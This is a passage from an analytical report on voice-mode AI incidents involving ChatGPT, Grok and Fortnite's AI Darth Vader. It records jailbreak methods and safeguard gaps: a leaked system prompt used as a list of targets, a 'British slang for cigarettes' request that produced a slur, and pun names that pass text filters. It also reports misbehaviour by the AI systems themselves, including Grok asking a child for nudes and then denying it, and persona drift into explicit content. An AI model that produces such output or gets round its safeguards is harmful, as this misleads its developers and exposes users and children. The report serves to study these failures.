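On 27 September, two days after publishing the system prompt, Pliny posted another well-known clip, a deliberate jailbreak in which ChatGPT rapped "WAP", a sexually explicit song by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion. Pliny boasted that this required ChatGPT to change its apparent race, impersonate a public figure, sing, swear, moan, make sound effects and reproduce copyrighted lyrics. The leaked list of prohibitions included singing and impersonating public figures, so Pliny seems to have used it as a set of targets.

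Futurism listened to the recording and described a crude, uncomfortable imitation of a Black accent. It couldn't confirm how Pliny had produced it, though it guessed at clever prompting and asked Pliny for an explanation. That makes the clip better attested than most, but only as a recording. Anyone hearing it has to take Pliny's word for what came before. (Futurism also wrote that Pliny had mistaken the artist for Nicki Minaj. The post says "in the style of Nicki Minaj", which could simply have been part of the request.)

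If the recording is genuine, it shows how much OpenAI's separate checks left uncovered. The voice classifier ended a conversation when the output voice stopped matching the chosen preset. Pliny's post named the preset as Maple, and the output may have remained recognisably Maple's voice with an added accent. Accents were allowed. In October, Willison (2024) reported in *ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent* that ChatGPT would readily play a Californian pelican with a thick Russian accent who spoke only Spanish.

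The text checks also had gaps. OpenAI blocked replies when a transcript of the user's speech contained erotic or violent language, but a user could ask for "WAP" by title without saying an explicit word. In the output, the moderation model blocked only certain high-severity categories, which may not have included rude lyrics sung by an adult voice. Both checks used transcripts, so they would probably have missed the moans.

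Recordings from before the general release are tamer. In June 2024, OpenAI accidentally gave a few people early access, and a Reddit user called RozziTheCreator recorded ChatGPT telling a spooky story with thunder in the background. Willison (2024), in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview*, thought the clip was probably real because OpenAI had confirmed the accidental rollout to Tom's Guide. That confirmation covers only the access, so there is still only the Reddit user's word that the recording is real. The user doesn't appear to have broken any rule, and the model apparently added the thunder as part of telling the story.

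None of these recordings contains instructions for a crime or a weapon. The most worrying output on record from the test period came from OpenAI's own red teaming. Testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and produce conspiracy theories, and worried that listeners would find these more convincing than text, particularly if the user told the model to speak with emotion.

OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races to measure how far audio shifted their political preferences. Conversations with the AI moved opinions 65% as far as conversations with a person, and AI audio clips moved them 78% as far as clips of a person. When OpenAI asked again a week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8%, and that of the clips was slightly negative. The voice was therefore less persuasive than a human, at least about party politics. OpenAI didn't report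 a test of how persuasive a jailbroken voice is when it delivers a conspiracy theory with feeling.

### Limits that seemed to move

While Pliny was deliberately testing the rules, ordinary subscribers on OpenAI's forum were trying to work out what the rules were. Their posts conflict, and the circulating copies are undated.

| What users tried | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Coughs, sneezes, yawns, burps and laughs | Worked on the first day, then mostly stopped after the general launch |
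| Coughs, accents and different pitches | Failed for the first couple of days, then worked consistently |
| A "Russian mob accent" | Worked at first, then blocked completely |
| Having the model hear the user's voice, not just the words | No sign of it one day, frequent by the following night |
| Having the model recognise a British accent | Worked once; later the model said it was going only by text |

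The user who reported the cough disappearing suspected that OpenAI had tightened the limits because a minority had misused them. The user who saw it appear thought something had changed in the opposite direction. Both could be right, because the first user contrasted the first day with the period "since the general launch", which suggests they had access during the summer test, when the rules may have been different.

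But several things other than a change of rules could produce the same experience. One user in *Advanced Voice Mode Limited* guessed that OpenAI had needed a day or two to get enough copies of the new model running. Another suspected OpenAI of quietly sending some conversations through the old transcription system, because Whisper cost developers a tenth as much per minute as GPT-4o's audio input. There's no proof of that, but it would explain why the assistant seemed to hear only the words in some sessions. The same model can also answer the same request differently by chance.

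A single blocked request, such as the one for a "Russian mob accent", proves little. Willison's pelican spoke with a Russian accent in late October, so if the forum user's request really was blocked, the word "mob" may have been the problem, or the refusal may have been a one-off.

Safeguards also made the model look less capable than it was, because a model trained to withhold speakers' names and hedge about their accents can easily seem unable to hear. One user asked ChatGPT to tell two people in a room apart by voice, and it replied that this was impossible. Another user, who started the thread *Advanced Voice Mode isn't actually multimodal (no audio input)?*, sang to ChatGPT, which replied that he had been "quoting" the song and that it had received only a transcript.

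Researchers also had trouble telling whether GPT-4o was refusing a task or failing at it. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reported that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some tasks in Dynamic-SUPERB, a benchmark for speech models, although other models did well on them. To find out how often GPT-4o was refusing, the study used a second model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge whether each response was a refusal. Forum users had no such check, and many instead asked ChatGPT about its own abilities and got contradictory answers.

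In the thread *Advanced Voice Mode Limited*, a user testing whether ChatGPT could pick items at random reported hearing what sounded like their own voice say "Yeah, it really is" at the end of one of its remarks. The words were still there when they replayed the message, and they insisted they had never said them. If the post is accurate, ChatGPT imitated the user's voice, as OpenAI had found it could in its own tests, and the voice classifier missed it. The user may also have said the words and forgotten. Neither explanation would make this a jailbreak, and as far as the thread shows, nobody else heard the recording.

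### Copyright caution or safety rule

OpenAI says it banned singing because of copyright, and that explanation fits the evidence best. Willison read the system card the same way on the day OpenAI published it, as a precaution against the model reproducing recordings from its training data. He said he was really sad about the ban.

The ban went much further than copyright does, since many lullabies and operas are long out of copyright and nobody owns a hummed scale. One forum user argued that OpenAI, which had just raised $6.6 billion, could afford a few copyright claims. He speculated, without evidence, that the company was "spooked" by how alive the voice seemed.

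The ban probably covered all singing because a narrower one would have been hard to enforce. To allow only songs in the public domain, a filter would have to recognise a tune within a few notes, in any key, even when sung slightly wrong, and know who owned it. A new performance of an old song may also resemble a recording that somebody owns. Forbidding all singing takes one line in the system prompt. The money OpenAI had raised matters little here, since a rich company is more attractive to sue.

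Smith's duet doesn't fit well with the copyright explanation, though. ChatGPT had been shouting song lyrics for some time before it started singing "Eleanor Rigby", and copyright protects lyrics whether or not anyone sings them. If copyright was the concern, the safeguards had already failed before ChatGPT began to sing.

The main evidence that the singing ban was a safety rule is where it appears. OpenAI published it in a safety report, and the leaked prompt lists it beside the bans on imitating public figures and identifying speakers. Singing and impersonation are also linked in practice, because someone who asks for a famous song will often want it in the singer's voice. Pliny's "WAP" combined the two and added sexual content. Singing also changes a voice a lot, which might have made the preset check less reliable. However, OpenAI hasn't given any of these as its reason, and its separate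 rule against imitation already covered the worst of these risks. The ban probably reduced some safety risks as a side effect of avoiding lawsuits.

An assistant that sings a Beatles song exposes OpenAI to a complaint from the rights holder but doesn't harm the listener. Headlines about a chatbot breaking its rules don't usually distinguish this from a chatbot that coaches a burglar, and a count of "voice jailbreaks" that combines the two would be of little use for judging how serious the breaches are.

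### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In August, before the duet, OpenAI said it would track how well its measures against copyrighted output worked and refine them over time. It also said that its usage policies forbid bypassing safeguards and that it enforces them through monitoring. Futurism's article quotes no comment from OpenAI on either clip and mentions no action against Smith or Pliny.

OpenAI also announced no change to the singing rule in those weeks. At the end of October, a month after the duet, Willison wrote that ChatGPT might refuse to sing "unless you jailbreak it", so both the refusal and ways around it still existed. The only evidence on whether OpenAI adjusted its other limits comes from forum posts, which conflict. OpenAI could have been rewriting the system prompt every few days without telling anyone, and Pliny's copy is of a single version, from the first day after the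 rollout began.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still refuses to sing as of November 2026. OpenAI's help page for voice says users can ask for a different tone, pace or response style, but neither it nor the GPT-Live system card mentions singing. OpenAI had red teamers test GPT-Live on impersonation, speaker identification, childlike voices, scams and distorted audio, among other things. The model already complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation, so the company concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

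Silence in these documents doesn't mean permission, because OpenAI could have kept the rule in a system prompt that it doesn't publish.

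## Grok's voice mode: behaviour the developer allowed and behaviour users forced

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released a voice mode for Grok 3 that was designed to curse, insult users and act out sexual scenes. Subscribers could select these behaviours from a menu, whereas ChatGPT users had to find a way around its refusals. OpenAI had given paying subscribers its own voice mode five months earlier, and it refused even to sing.

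A shocking recording of Grok is weak evidence of a jailbreak, which requires a user to get past a safeguard on purpose. Grok may have been playing a persona as xAI wrote it, following instructions the user wrote, or breaking one of xAI's rules.

### The personas xAI shipped

Voice mode at first required a Premium+ or SuperGrok subscription and worked only in the iPhone app, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*. All the personas used the same female voice. Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* describes most of them. Storyteller, Meditation and Professor were tame. Romantic stuttered and sounded unsure, and Conspiracy tended to talk about UFOs and Bigfoot. Two others played an unlicensed psychologist and a doctor. "Sexy", which xAI labelled 18+, behaved like a phone sex line, and "Unhinged" swore constantly and belittled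 the user. Subscribers could also create their own characters.

xAI had described Unhinged before anyone could use it. In January 2025, TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an 'Unhinged Mode'* (2025) quoted an xAI FAQ page that promised answers "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like those of an amateur stand-up comic. Musk had teased the mode the previous April.

Techzine thought the real novelty was that a technology company was officially offering an uncensored voice, which had previously required a jailbreak or an open-source hack. It was less impressed by the conversation, because tests had found that Grok repeated itself and got stuck in loops.

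xAI gave outsiders little to judge the product by. OpenAI had published a long safety report on GPT-4o, but a commentator on the forum LessWrong complained in *Grok Grok* that xAI's announcement of Grok 3 left readers "totally in the dark" about safety. Anyone who wanted to know what xAI forbade had to work it out from the terms of service and the acceptable use policy.

### Goodside's thirty-second scream

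Riley Goodside, an AI researcher, posted the best-known recording from the launch on X on 24 February 2025. In it, he kept interrupting Grok's Unhinged personality. Grok let out a scream that he called inhuman and timed at 30 seconds, then insulted him and hung up.

TechRadar's *Grok 3's voice mode is unhinged, and that's the point* described an AI that grew frustrated and finally snapped. Goodside explained in his caption that Grok got louder in response to his "repeated, interrupting requests to yell louder". Someone who heard only the end of the clip could easily think Grok had lost its temper unprompted.

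xAI had promised the swearing and the insult, and its published rules didn't forbid screaming. Goodside didn't bypass any safeguard, so the recording isn't a jailbreak. Making the same request to ChatGPT would have been closer to a jailbreak, since OpenAI had some evidence that GPT-4o refused to make sound effects.

The hang-up is harder to classify. A model can end a call only if the developer has set up some output that ends the session, so either xAI had given Unhinged that ability or the connection happened to drop at that moment. A deliberate feature seems much more likely, but none of the three outlets that described the clip reported asking xAI.

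### Personas as written instructions

In August 2025, Grok's website exposed the instructions behind many of its personas. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* reported that they included a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist that xAI had told to convince users that a secret cabal runs the world. xAI also told the conspiracy theorist to keep people engaged with follow-up questions. According to MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*, xAI told a comedian persona to come up with crude and insane ideas, and to do whatever else it took to surprise the listener. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry of 18 August, *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), called these intentional design choices.

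The exposed instructions are six months newer than the voice mode, so they may differ from the ones behind Goodside's call. They show that xAI built a persona by writing a system prompt. If Unhinged works the same way, selecting it adds instructions to be offensive but doesn't switch off the model's safety training, which still has some influence over the rest of its behaviour.

A custom character works in much the same way, except that the user, rather than xAI, writes the text. This may make little difference to the model, but it matters a lot in deciding who is responsible.

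A few lines of instructions can change Grok's behaviour a great deal. In July 2025, after its text chatbot posted offensive material from the @grok account on X, xAI ran experiments and traced the cause to a handful of lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI called the result "undesired behavior" and said that Grok had ignored its core values to be engaging. Similar instructions made a voice persona offensive, but xAI treated that as a feature.

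### Slurs on stableronaldo's stream

The streamer stableronaldo had Grok produce racist slurs and graphic sexual role-play for his live audience. The evidence is thin. It comes from Spilled's *stableronaldo demos Grok Unhinged mode causing AI to output racist slurs*, an undated article with an image from his Twitch channel. The article reports that the words played out loud but doesn't name the voice mode.

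Spilled gives two explanations for the slurs and doesn't reconcile them. One is that Ron switched on Unhinged, a setting that the article says removes Grok's guardrails, and that slurs are the expected result. Screenshots show the Unhinged toggle in his settings, but Spilled cites only unnamed "sources familiar with the platform" for what it does. The other is in a screenshot caption: "It's custom instructions, he told it to do that."

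If the toggle alone was enough to produce the clip, Ron was using the product as sold. If he had also written instructions asking for slurs, he is mostly responsible, and the clip is poor evidence of what other people would hear from Unhinged. Running Unhinged again without any such instructions would help show which was the case, but Spilled doesn't report that anyone tried.

Outside evidence from the text version of Grok favours the caption. Futurism reported that from mid-March 2025 users on X spent weeks manipulating it into posting racial slurs, in one case with wordplay about a country's name. They wouldn't have needed tricks if Grok produced slurs on request, so something in its training or instructions was discouraging them. But the text version was a different product, and a persona that xAI had told to be offensive might need less encouragement.

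Whether Ron jailbroke Grok also depends on whether xAI forbids slurs. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which was in force when voice mode launched, prohibits the sexualisation of children, pornographic likenesses, fraud, stalking and weapons development, among other things. Neither that version nor the one from August 2026 lists slurs or hate speech, though a very broad reading of the request to "be a good human" could cover them. Ron was more likely to have broken a streaming platform's rules, because platforms typically ban hate speech even when a machine is speaking. Spilled found no statement from Ron, xAI or any platform.

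The broadcast probably belongs with output that needed a user's custom instructions, but the only evidence for this is an anonymous caption. Calling it a jailbreak would also require evidence that the user defeated a safeguard, and a persona that xAI marketed as offensive is unlikely to have had one.

### A football debate in a Tesla

The most serious report about Grok's voice comes from the Canadian journalist Farah Nasser, who said it asked her 12-year-old son to send nudes when no one had tried to provoke it. In October 2025, she was driving her Tesla while her son, her 10-year-old daughter and her daughter's 10-year-old friend talked to the car's built-in Grok and debated whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer.

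Grok had reached Teslas in the United States that summer and in Canada only that month. AutoGuide's *Tesla's Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* lists five voices in the car, including Gork, a "lazy male". Nasser's son had chosen Gork shortly before the football debate. She told CBC that the label did not indicate what Gork was like, and that a word such as "R-rated" would have kept her child from pressing the button.

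MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk's Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) adds that the car's "not safe for work" setting and kids mode were both off. Nasser hadn't thought a conversation about football would require kids mode.

She was driving and didn't record the remark. Once home, she sent the children inside and filmed herself questioning Grok. The TikTok video drew 3.4 million views. Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request* reports the exchange. She asked what Grok had earlier wanted her to send, and it answered, "A nude, probably." She then told it that it had been talking to a ten-year-old. Grok denied having asked, and later joked that "nude" might have been a typo for "newt".

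Language models often answer questions about their past behaviour with whatever fits the conversation, so that answer doesn't prove what Grok said earlier. But in the exchange as Daily Hive reports it, Grok brought up nudes first. Either it could still draw on the earlier conversation, which supports her account, or it guessed, which means that Gork turned sexual in answer to a fairly neutral question with the adult setting off. The filmed part is the better evidence because other people can check it.

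As Nasser reported it, the remark fits neither the persona's label nor any instructions from the user. xAI's policy for its customers prohibits the sexualisation of children but doesn't cover what Grok itself may do. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) also set a minimum age of 13, so a 12-year-old shouldn't have been using Grok, but passengers in a car don't each have to sign up. When Daily Hive asked xAI's media department about the incident, it received the reply "Legacy media lies."

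### Companions and age controls

By August 2025 Grok also had companions, animated characters with persistent personalities. Ani, the best known, is a flirtatious, blonde, adults-only anime character who steers conversations towards sex. Rudi, a red panda, has two versions. Good Rudi is the only companion available to users who give an age under 18, and Bad Rudi, on the adult version of the app, talks about a range of objectionable behaviour.

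Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested Grok with accounts set to ages 13 to 17. In its January 2026 assessment, *Grok and @grok on X*, it judged the risk to teenagers unacceptable. After long conversations, Good Rudi, the character meant for teenagers, began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with explicit sexual content.

That broke xAI's own rule, because the company had closed those companions to minors. Common Sense Media doesn't explain the cause. Long conversations also weakened ChatGPT's limits, as when a guessing game led to a duet, but drift in a conversation wouldn't by itself explain a change of voice. Some part of the app that should have kept the characters separate probably failed as well.

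A teenager needn't wait for Good Rudi to malfunction. The testers found two easy ways around the age limits:

- Grok's website didn't ask for an age, so anyone could reach the adult companions and the Sexy and Conspiracy modes.
- The mobile app asked for a date of birth and accepted any answer. Users who gave an age under 18 got only a story mode and a trivia game for voice, plus ordinary chat and Good Rudi.

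Grok also ignored hints that it was talking to a minor, such as mentions of classes and parents. Sometimes it asked whether the user was 18 and accepted a yes. (Apple's App Store rated the app for ages 13 and up.)

Common Sense Media's public summary describes what testers could get Grok to do but gives no rates, so it's hard to know how often a teenager would encounter the same behaviour. The summary covers text, images and the @grok account as well as voice. These limits matter least for the findings about age checks, because a website that never asks for an age lets in users of any age.

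Lying about a date of birth deliberately bypasses a safeguard, but it falls just short of a jailbreak because it changes which product the user gets, not how the model behaves. A 15-year-old who claims to be 30 and then talks to Ani gets the character that xAI wrote for adults.

### What xAI told its users

xAI's terms have long included a warning about coarse output. It predates the voice mode, since it already appeared in the terms of January 2025. In a later version of its *Terms of Service*, xAI tied coarse and sexual replies to users who "choose certain features" or who use suggestive language themselves. A persona is exactly that kind of feature.

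| Date | Document | What the company told users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | Acceptable use policy | Don't circumvent safeguards without the company's "official blessing" |
| 14 February 2025 | Terms of service | Grok may reply with coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence, and parents should monitor teenagers |
| 14 August 2026 | Acceptable use policy | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" |
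| 27 October 2026 | Terms of service | Some features or suggestive input may lead to coarse or sexual replies, and safeguards for minors apply "as required by applicable law" |

In 2025, Grok's developer warned that the assistant's output might be "not appropriate for all ages". By the time it issued its 2026 documents, the company had renamed itself SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) refers instead to output that users "may consider inappropriate for a particular context", which makes appropriateness a matter of the user's taste rather than age.

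The company also counts Grok's replies as "User Content". It holds users responsible for this content and disclaims responsibility for it. Taken literally, the term includes what a persona says even when the company wrote the persona's instructions. The company holds parents responsible for everything a minor does with the service.

The warning fits the scream Goodside got well, since he chose Unhinged and asked it to yell, but it fits Nasser's account poorly, because her son had picked a voice with a bland description and was talking about football, with the adult content setting off.

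xAI did change other parts of Grok under pressure. After weeks of public anger over sexualised images of real people, it announced in January 2026 that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs to show them in revealing clothing, according to Agarwal (2026), in *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash*. It also declared zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and "unwanted sexual content". Those measures were about images, and they came while several countries were investigating the company. Daily Hive's account of the Tesla incident mentions no comparable change to voice.

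### The argument over the permissive mode

Musk's case for Grok is that companies like OpenAI make their models too sanitised and politically correct. A version of this argument is reasonable for voice, since an adult who pays for a subscription and selects a mode marked 18+ knows roughly what to expect and gets it without a jailbreak. ChatGPT users, by contrast, went to considerable trouble to get a "DAN" boyfriend who mostly flirted and swore. Some Grok customers still find it too strict. *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored* (Novak, 2026) reports on consumer complaints about Grok that Novak requested from the US Federal Trade Commission, and takes its title from one of them.

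Critics doubt that adult choice drives the design. The Washington Post reported that sexual content was part of a strategy to hold users' attention. vc.ru's *Возможность создания сексуализированного контента в Grok была частью стратегии* summarises the investigation in Russian. According to the Post, Musk repeatedly proposed at meetings that xAI measure how long people talked to Grok. xAI tuned Ani to use emotional and sexual incentives and deliberately let users undress her. Employees who worked on Grok's data encountered many sexual recordings, some from Tesla passengers.

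Common Sense Media describes the same approach from the user's side. Time spent with a companion raises the "relationship" level, streaks unlock clothing, and notifications invite the user back into a sexual scene. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, June 2026) relayed a report that "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. The figure isn't specific to voice, but with traffic like that, the company could lose a lot of business by tightening restrictions on the personas.

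TechRadar objected that the personas could give bad advice. An "Unlicensed Therapist" could mislead someone who needs help, and a persona that encourages conspiracy theories might go badly wrong. An 18+ label addresses neither risk, because adults can also be lonely, ill or credulous.

### What is left to jailbreak

Grok's Unhinged voice mode is designed to swear, so getting it to swear isn't a jailbreak. The more a developer allows, the fewer outputs count as jailbreaks, and a developer that prohibited nothing would have none. Judged by the number of jailbreaks, Grok's voice mode would look safer than ChatGPT's simply because it openly offered what OpenAI refused. Comparing the two products requires looking at what people heard and who heard it, as well as whether the developer prohibited it.

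Grok's remaining rules cover sexual content involving children, pornographic likenesses of real people and help with weapons, and getting around them is still a jailbreak in the usual sense. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had got Grok to make graphic images with a prompt that never explicitly asked for them. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the same prompt, so it had a safeguard that sometimes worked. The attack targeted image generation rather than voice mode, and Grok's developer didn't respond to Axios.

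Allowed and forced behaviour are hardest to distinguish in custom characters. SpaceXSI bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) but defines neither, and it also says there that it wants to "maximize your control" over Grok. A user who writes a foul-mouthed character is using that control, but one who writes very similar text to get something the presets won't provide might be breaking the policy. Without a published list of what each persona must refuse, only the company can tell the two cases apart.

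As of mid-November 2026, SpaceXSI shows no sign of abandoning its permissive approach. Common Sense Media still found the unhinged, sexy, romantic and conspiracy modes in January, and the October terms still warn of coarse language and sexual situations. The minimum age remains 13, and users up to 17 need a parent's permission. SpaceXSI now promises safeguards for minors where the law requires them, but it doesn't say in the terms what they are or whether the website now asks users their age.

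## The AI Darth Vader in Fortnite, May 2025

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online shooting game Fortnite. Players could talk to the Star Wars villain, who answered in an AI recreation of the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who voiced him in the films and died in 2024. Just over two hours later, clips of Vader swearing and using a homophobic slur were circulating on X.

Jailbreaks are easier to identify in clips of Vader than in clips of Grok, because Epic had instructed Vader's model not to use offensive words, whereas Grok's developer sold swearing as a feature. Epic also replied publicly to individual clips, so the evidence doesn't come only from the people who posted them.

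### The morning by the clock

Vader first appeared as an enemy on the map. According to Epic Games' launch announcement, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), the first squad to recruit him could take turns talking to him by pressing a special button. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* gives most of the times for that morning. Wutz's *Predictably, Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader is already swearing* (2025) adds two more, the times of its first version and its update.

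| Eastern time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The update with Vader goes live | PC Gamer |
| By 8:30 | X users share a clip of Vader swearing at the streamer Loserfruit | PC Gamer |
| About 9:10 | The X user GasSpares shows Vader using a homophobic slur | PC Gamer |
| 10:29 | Epic's reaction is still unclear | Wutz |
| 11:19 | Epic announces a hotfix for the swearing | PC Gamer |
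| 12:00 | The article's update reports the hotfix | Wutz |

A hotfix is a correction that a developer pushes to a live product without a full update. Epic said on X that it had pushed this one "immediately". In a statement to a Kotaku reporter, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025), Epic claimed to have done so "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game".

The 30 minutes therefore run from Loserfruit's conversation, not from when the clip spread. She must have had that conversation before 8:30, so if Epic's claim is true, the fix was live by 9:00. Epic didn't announce it until 11:19, but it could have fixed the filter well before writing the post. None of the coverage describes anyone repeating Loserfruit's question between 9:00 and 11:19, so the claim rests on Epic's word.

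The slur clip doesn't disprove it either. GasSpares may have recorded the clip some time before posting it, and a fix for one swear word wouldn't necessarily stop a slur. But if Epic did fix the swearing by 9:00 and the slur came afterwards, the fix was narrow.

To fix the problem in half an hour, Epic could have edited its written instructions or added words to a filter, but it couldn't have retrained the underlying model, which belongs to Google.

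### Gemini wrote the lines and ElevenLabs spoke them

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote Vader's replies, and Flash v2.5, a speech model from ElevenLabs, converted them to speech in Jones's voice. Players' recordings went directly to Gemini, according to *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader*, a press report that summarises Epic's FAQ. The system was almost a cascaded pipeline, since it produced each answer as text before converting it to speech, but no separate program transcribed the player's question.

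Vader should have been easier to guard than ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, because Epic could check each reply before anyone heard it and players were already used to a short pause before Vader answered.

The game also gave Vader information about the match. VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* lists squad members' names and weapons, nearby loot, the distance to the storm and descriptions of the cosmetic items players were wearing. This helps explain how he could remark on another player's costume or discuss the merits of a Jeep parked in the game.

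Epic could draw on three layers of protection. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* mentions the first, and Epic told the outlet by email that its own team had built the other two:

- Gemini's own safety settings, which let a developer adjust how strictly the model blocks broad categories of harmful content
- Epic's system instructions, the written rules that came with the character
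- Epic's filters, which were meant to stop any reply that broke Fortnite's community rules or could harm players

Epic didn't publish the instructions, but people who search Fortnite's files for hidden material found some of them. One of these leakers, Hypex, reported that Vader was told to avoid terrorism and sexual or romantic language and to "never say or repeat any offensive word". Kotaku credited another, Wenso, with finding bans on gambling and on discussing V-Bucks, the game's currency. Game File also mentions politics, negative body image and child exploitation.

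These leaks are probably more reliable than Pliny's copy of ChatGPT's voice prompt, because Wenso's findings came from the game's code rather than the model's output.

### Three kinds of trick

Loserfruit asked Vader a question about food that included one mild swear word and one strong one. Vader paused, repeated both words and told her, "Such vulgarity does not become you." Her squad laughed loudly.

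Epic had foreseen this, because the leaked rule forbids repeating an offensive word as well as saying one. But Epic had also instructed Gemini to play a stern Sith Lord, who would naturally scold a rude apprentice by repeating her words. Gemini stayed in character and broke the rule, so the system instructions failed first. Gemini's safety settings were unlikely to help, since a complaint about bad language isn't hateful or dangerous.

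The remaining safeguard was Epic's filters, which should have caught a common swear word before the synthesiser read it out. They missed it, and anyone could find that gap by swearing normally.

She may have found it by accident, since nothing in the clip shows that she expected Vader to repeat her. A jailbreak has to be deliberate, so her question may not count as one. Anyone who copied the question after seeing the clip was jailbreaking Vader. Wutz describes players competing to get the most heinous line out of him.

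In GasSpares's clip, Vader says something about "the lexicon of carcinogens" just before a slur that is also an ordinary British word for a cigarette. PC Gamer concluded from this phrase that he was answering a request for British slang for cigarettes.

An instruction not to say offensive words is unclear when a word is offensive in only one sense, and Gemini evidently took the word in its harmless sense. The safety settings presumably evaluated the reply in the same context and allowed it. A simple list of banned words would have blocked the slur in any sense, so Epic's filter either didn't include the word or made an exception for context.

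GamesRadar+ couldn't tell how the players had done it or whether they had edited the clip. Epic replied on X that Vader "was replying to the player's prompt around 'carcinogens'" and that it had changed how he would respond. This removed most of the doubt, since Epic is unlikely to have announced a fix for a faked clip.

Players also used names that look ordinary in writing but sound obscene aloud. PC Gamer says there is evidence that one of the oldest, "Mike Hawk", worked on Vader, though it doesn't describe the clip. The name contains no banned word, so it passes a text filter. Gemini's settings also treat it as an ordinary name, and the system instructions help only if the model recognizes the pun.

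The name becomes obscene only when the synthesiser reads it aloud, after the last of the checks that Epic described. A text chatbot would return the same name as two harmless words, which the user would have to say aloud to hear the obscenity. The trick therefore works better on a voice assistant, even one that produces its answers as text before speaking them.

### What Epic did about it

PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes both of Epic's replies on X, one about the swearing and the other about the "carcinogens" exchange. In each, Epic said it had already pushed a hotfix. Epic announced no change to the model, the voice or the range of subjects Vader would discuss.

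Epic also said that if a player repeatedly tries to make Vader break his rules, he eventually leaves the squad, and that player can't recruit him again in the same session. This slows trial and error, because the player has to find Vader and win him over in a later session before trying again. But Epic hasn't explained how the system counts attempts, and it may not recognise a question about cigarettes as an attempt.

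The age controls were stricter than Grok's. Disney, which owns Star Wars, announced that players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that is higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader. Children's access was off until an adult turned it on. Grok's mobile app accepted any date of birth, and its website had no date-of-birth prompt.

PC Gamer's launch report mentions these controls, citing the FAQ, so Epic had probably built them before the clips appeared. Aftermath's *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has, Predictably, Been A Comedy Of Errors* lists the parental setting alongside the hotfix, which could suggest that the setting was part of the fix. Disney's wording covers children who talk to Vader but doesn't mention a child who hears him answer a teammate. No setting in Fortnite could keep a child from seeing the clips on social media.

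Players could also report anything Vader said. Epic didn't keep players' audio or transcripts of their speech, but it could read Vader's side of a conversation when someone reported it. This protected privacy but weakened safety somewhat, since a reviewer would see the slur without the question that prompted it. The GasSpares clip probably gave Epic more information than a report would have.

### A word or a weakness

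Epic's fixes seem to have mostly targeted specific words. Its reply about carcinogens addressed one line of questioning, and Kotaku reported that it had patched expletives out of Vader's vocabulary. Players then wore down the chatbot's defences in other ways and got it to say slurs. Taylor-Hill wrote in *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* that Epic was quick to fix each slip but that the job was "proving tricky".

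Many of the replies that embarrassed Epic contained no banned words, so a word filter would pass them. Vader told one player that their performance suggested they were adopted, and he called Spanish "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". Asked about Pride Month, he dismissed it as "a fleeting celebration of identity" and told the player to cling to their delusions. These replies were close to what Epic asked for, since a contemptuous villain will show contempt for any subject a player raises.

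In a separate clip, Loserfruit got Vader to talk about romantic partners, a topic that GamesRadar+ said was apparently also off limits. The hotfix for swearing wouldn't have affected that conversation.

Still, a word filter is more useful here than in most chatbots. The clips spread because a famous voice said a few particular words, not because Vader gave out recipes for explosives. Epic could list those words and check each reply for them before anyone heard it. A complete list, including variants and words with a second meaning, would have prevented both of the best-known clips. Epic would have needed another measure to catch the names, such as a check on how a reply sounds, and a third to stop the insults.

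Epic could have fixed the problem more thoroughly by narrowing what Vader would talk about, but players liked him because he would talk about anything. According to Aftermath, some players complained after the fix that he had become boring. Epic may have restricted him more than it announced, or the novelty may have worn off. The top commenter in a Reddit thread about bringing the technology back said Vader had been fun for one night.

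Epic's executives presented the incident as a normal part of running such a product. Saxs Persson, who runs the Fortnite ecosystem at Epic, told The Verge in June that the swearing had been a "learning experience" and that his team had built several layers of safety checks. Peters also quotes him in *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite* as saying that Epic does its best on the first day but that having fixes ready quickly matters more.

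This approach is reasonable for swearing, because swearing that lasts half an hour does little damage. It would work much less well for a product that could give dangerous advice. It also depends on players posting the tricks that work, and a player who wants to keep using a trick has good reason not to post it.

The following week, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary. The union accused Llama of replacing performers' work with AI voices without giving notice or bargaining, and said that other actors had previously matched Vader's voice in video games. It also said it supported the right of actors and their estates to license digital replicas. The charge was unrelated to Vader's swearing.

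### Epic gives creators the same tools

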